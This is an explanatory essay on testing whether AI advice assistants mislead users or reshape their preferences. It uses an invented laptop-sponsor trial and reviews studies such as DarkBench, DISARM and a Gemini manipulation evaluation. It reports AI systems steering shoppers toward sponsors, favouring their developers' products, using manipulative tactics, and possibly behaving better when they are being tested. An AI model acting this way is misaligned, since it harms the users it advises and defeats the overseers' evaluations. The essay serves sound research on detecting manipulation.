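The figures in this example are invented. Three assistants, Matcher, Seller and Corrector, each advise 1,000 people with X's maker as the sponsor. At the start, half of each group favour X and half favour Y. The researchers then repeat the trial with 1,000 similar people and Y's maker as the sponsor.

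| | Matcher | Seller | Corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched from Y to X | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Switched from X to Y | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Chose X when X's maker was the sponsor | 500 | 780 | 780 |
| Chose X when Y's maker was the sponsor | 500 | 220 | 780 |
| Switched back after disclosure | 10 of 400 | 90 of 320 | 8 of 320 |

Matcher changed 400 people's choices without changing total sales of either laptop. We would expect this if it helped people find the laptop that suited them, but an assistant that recommended laptops at random could also move 200 people from each laptop to the other, and changing its sponsor would make no difference either. To rule this out, researchers would have to look at who switched. If X has the longer battery life, the people who switched to it should mostly be those who said beforehand that they work away from a socket.

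With Seller, people switch in the opposite direction when the sponsor changes. The share choosing X falls from 78% to 22%, so at least 56% of people would buy whichever laptop the sponsor makes. Unless the two laptops suit them equally well, these people end up with the worse one under one of the two sponsors. Disclosure also made 28% of Seller's switchers change back, compared with 2.5% of Matcher's.

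Corrector produces the same movement as Seller for a different reason. In Corrector's case, X is better for nearly everyone, but many people underrate it because they have read reviews of an older model. Corrector tells them the truth, and 300 of them switch to X. A researcher who looked only at the direction of movement would suspect Corrector as much as Seller. The sponsor swap tells them apart, because Corrector gives the same advice whoever is paying.

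### Was it the beliefs or the weights?

The table still doesn't show whether Seller misled people or changed what they wanted. To find out, the researchers can use the measurements from before and after the conversation to work out what each person would have chosen if only their beliefs had changed, and if only their weights had.

For example, suppose one conversation about choosing between the Alder and the Birch both corrects the user's belief about the Birch's battery and doubles the weight the user gives to looks.

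| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Old beliefs, old weights | 25 | 24 |
| New beliefs, old weights | 25 | 33 |
| Old beliefs, new weights | 29 | 33 |
| New beliefs, new weights | 29 | 42 |

Either change would have been enough to make this user switch, so it would be arbitrary to credit the switch to one of them. Of the 300 people Seller moved to X, the researchers might find 200 for whom only the new beliefs would have been enough, 40 for whom only the new weights would have been enough, 40 for whom either would have been enough, and 20 who needed both. They could then check the new beliefs against the facts. If most of the 200 now underestimate Y's battery life, Seller mainly misled people.

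The comparison with experienced users gives a rough check on this. Suppose half of Seller's 1,000 people had used both laptops, and only 30 of the 320 switchers came from that half. Seller then probably changed people's beliefs, because it had little effect on those who already knew the laptops. If the switchers came equally from both halves, it more likely changed their weights.

### Changes that a good assistant also makes

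Even a perfect measurement of weights wouldn't show whether an assistant had done anything wrong. Suppose a user refuses to buy eggs from caged hens but has never thought about how farmers keep pigs. The assistant asks whether the same reasoning applies to pork, and the user comes to care more about the welfare of pigs. The trial would record a change in weights, as it would after the talk about looks, but many people would call this a good moral argument. The trial would also record a change if the assistant taught someone to enjoy opera.

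Influence can be acceptable even when it gives someone no new facts. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which may tell smokers nothing new but aren't clearly manipulative. They suggest asking people in advance what influence they want and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. The first answer is useful because the conversation can't have shaped it. But few people would think to say in advance that they were open to a particular argument, such as one about pigs.

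Many users also don't have a complete set of weights to record. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as neckline and material. For each feature, people could state a preference, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

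In the laptop trial, someone who had never heard of screen refresh rates might give them no weight at first and a lot of weight afterward. This could look like persuasion even if the assistant had only explained what a refresh rate is. Asking about the feature beforehand might also prompt people to form a preference before the assistant said anything. To check for this, researchers could skip the first questionnaire for a random half of the participants and see whether that half ended up with different weights.

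An assistant that never influenced preferences would often be unhelpful. Saracay and colleagues tested shopping assistants on simulated users who discover what they want as they talk. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given a user's full preferences, its accuracy was 94.3%. When it had to draw them out in five turns, the user picked the right item only 27.6% of the time, partly because the conversation taught the user too little. Each simulated user had a target item from the start, so the assistant could only uncover preferences, not create them. With real people, researchers often can't tell whether an assistant has uncovered a preference or created one.

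### What the sponsor swap catches and misses

The sponsor swap can detect influence that looks harmless in a transcript. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a simulated shopping assistant favoured a sponsor through the questions it asked, much as a laptop assistant might ask about looks but not battery life. The sponsored product was the best choice in 16 of 40 cases. The shopper ended up with it in 40% of cases when the questions were neutral and 70% when they were chosen to favour it. The slanted questions made 12 outcomes worse and none better. Swapping the sponsor would show that the questions depended on it.

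The result of a swap can depend on how users phrase their requests. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated Wu and colleagues' experiment with sponsored flights. Ten open-weight models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. Researchers who always asked for a table might therefore miss steering that affects users who ask more casually. Maier and colleagues also found three silent faults in the test software while reproducing the experiment, each of which shifted a result by tens of percentage points.

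A swap won't detect a bias unrelated to the sponsor, such as a habit of praising good design whoever is paying. Researchers can look for such habits by varying the products instead. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) shows a language model five hotels with randomly assigned reputation attributes and asks it to recommend one. Because the attributes are random, researchers can measure how much each one affects the recommendation. The same method would show how much weight an assistant's recommendations give to a laptop's looks. If the weight its users give to looks moved towards that figure over several months, the assistant might be passing on its own bias.

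Bias towards the developer's own products is another problem for testing, because researchers can't change who made the assistant. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested for this bias and five other kinds of harmful or manipulative behaviour, including flattery and changing a text's meaning when asked to summarise it. It gave 660 prompts to 14 models and used other models to judge the replies. On average, 48% of replies showed the behaviour being tested. Bias towards the developer's products appeared in 29% of replies to the prompts designed to test for it, with rates from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4.

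These models are now old. Kran and colleagues also wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour, so 48% isn't an estimate of how often it happened in ordinary use. DarkBench can show that a model praised its developer's products, but because it doesn't involve any users, it can't show whether anyone came to believe the praise or to want something different.

Any of these tests can also give a reassuring result if an assistant behaves better when researchers are testing it. Kran and colleagues cite evidence that training models on safety benchmarks can in effect let them cheat. They also couldn't examine the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots, and the sponsor swap has the same limitation. Researchers who write their own instructions learn what a model will do for a sponsor, but not whether a company has given it one. They would need the company's cooperation or a regulator's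 powers to test the product people use.

### What disclosure does to people

The informed-revision test can wrongly indicate that an assistant did harm, because people may reject a good choice when they learn that someone tried to influence it. Salvi and colleagues call this reactance. In their book experiment, some people gave up their book after the debriefing even when the chatbot had described every book neutrally, so a reversal alone doesn't show that an assistant misled anyone.

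Researchers could separate distrust from mistaken beliefs by disclosing the influence in two stages and letting people choose again after each. They would first say who was paying the assistant. They would then correct the assistant's errors and supply whatever it left out, such as the six tests that the Birch didn't win. People who changed their minds at the first stage would be reacting to the motive, and people who changed at the second would probably have had false or incomplete beliefs. Those who never changed might have been well informed, or they might have new weights that no fact would correct. Asking whether they approve of their weights wouldn't show which, because the conversation may have produced the approval too.

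Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tried disclosing the influence during the conversation. In their experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. About half used an interface called DISARM, which labelled replies that used manipulative tactics, starting from the chatbot's third reply. Users could open a label to see the relevant phrase, how it might affect them, and the hidden aim it might serve.

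People rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Without DISARM they moved 15.3 points towards the view the chatbot was promoting, and with it they moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. But every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so no group saw similar warnings attached to honest advice. We therefore can't tell how much of the reduction came from people learning to recognise manipulation and how much came from them discounting whatever the chatbot said. DISARM users rated the chatbot as less capable as well as less ethical, which suggests some general distrust.

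DISARM also relied on information that users of an ordinary assistant wouldn't have. The chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface took its labels from that plan. Smith and colleagues first tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled the same 100 replies, and their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them was at most 0.11. DISARM shows that good warnings can help, but not that software can produce them for an unfamiliar assistant. The experiment recorded only how true people thought the statements were and how confident they felt, so it can't show whether their weights changed.

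### Testing for manipulation instead

DISARM and DarkBench test for manipulation, which can occur in both informative and persuasive influence. Carroll and colleagues find that definitions of manipulation by AI draw on four characteristics.

| Mark | Meaning | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people increases the system's reward in training | A system may not act on the incentive, or may manipulate people without one |
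| Intent | The system plans its influence to serve some objective | Researchers don't agree on how to measure this |
| Covertness | People don't know how the system is trying to change them | Asking people whether they noticed can prompt them to say yes |
| Harm | People end up worse off than they would otherwise have been | Someone has to decide what would otherwise have happened and which changes are bad |

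The sponsor swap offers some evidence of intent in this sense. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system is probably planning its influence if it adapts its behaviour to keep that influence when circumstances change. Seller does something like this when it starts to favour Y after Y's maker becomes the sponsor. For a bias that nobody planned, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking instead at what the designers intended or could have foreseen.

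Covertness is a less reliable sign of manipulation than it seems. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out that guilt trips can manipulate people openly. If an assistant told a lonely user that it would be hurt if they ignored its advice, the user could see what it was doing and still give in.

None of the four marks distinguishes a change in beliefs from a change in weights. A lie about a battery, which changes a belief, could have all four, and so could a campaign that changed people's weights by making them ashamed of grey hair. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of incentives sets aside the difficulty of cleanly separating a person's beliefs from their preferences.

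The largest evaluation so far has the same gap. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. Some people talked to a version instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to a version with the same hidden goal but no such instructions, and a third group read one-sided information cards.

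In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained at least one such tactic, compared with 8.8% from the other version. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's minds about policy, and both did better than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to predict how much an assistant will influence people, as counting facts is for how much an advertisement will inform them.

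The health task shows why the results can't separate beliefs from weights. On a scale from 0 to 100, people marked their preference between a sleep supplement that worked quickly but could leave them groggy the next morning and one that worked slowly with less risk. Someone who moved towards the quick supplement may have come to think grogginess was unlikely, or may have decided to put up with it. Asking people how likely they thought grogginess was and how much it would bother them would have helped to tell these apart.

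Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closer to making the distinction. They used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025 separately for the risk of distorted beliefs, distorted value judgements and actions that didn't fit the user's values. Severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But the rating for value judgements measured how far users handed moral decisions over to Claude, which they can do without their own values changing.

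Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations but no clear case of a distorted value judgement. They warn that this doesn't mean there were none. For values, they relied on signs such as users returning to say that they regretted following the advice. Looking for regret would miss Ruth, who is glad that she turned down the promotion.
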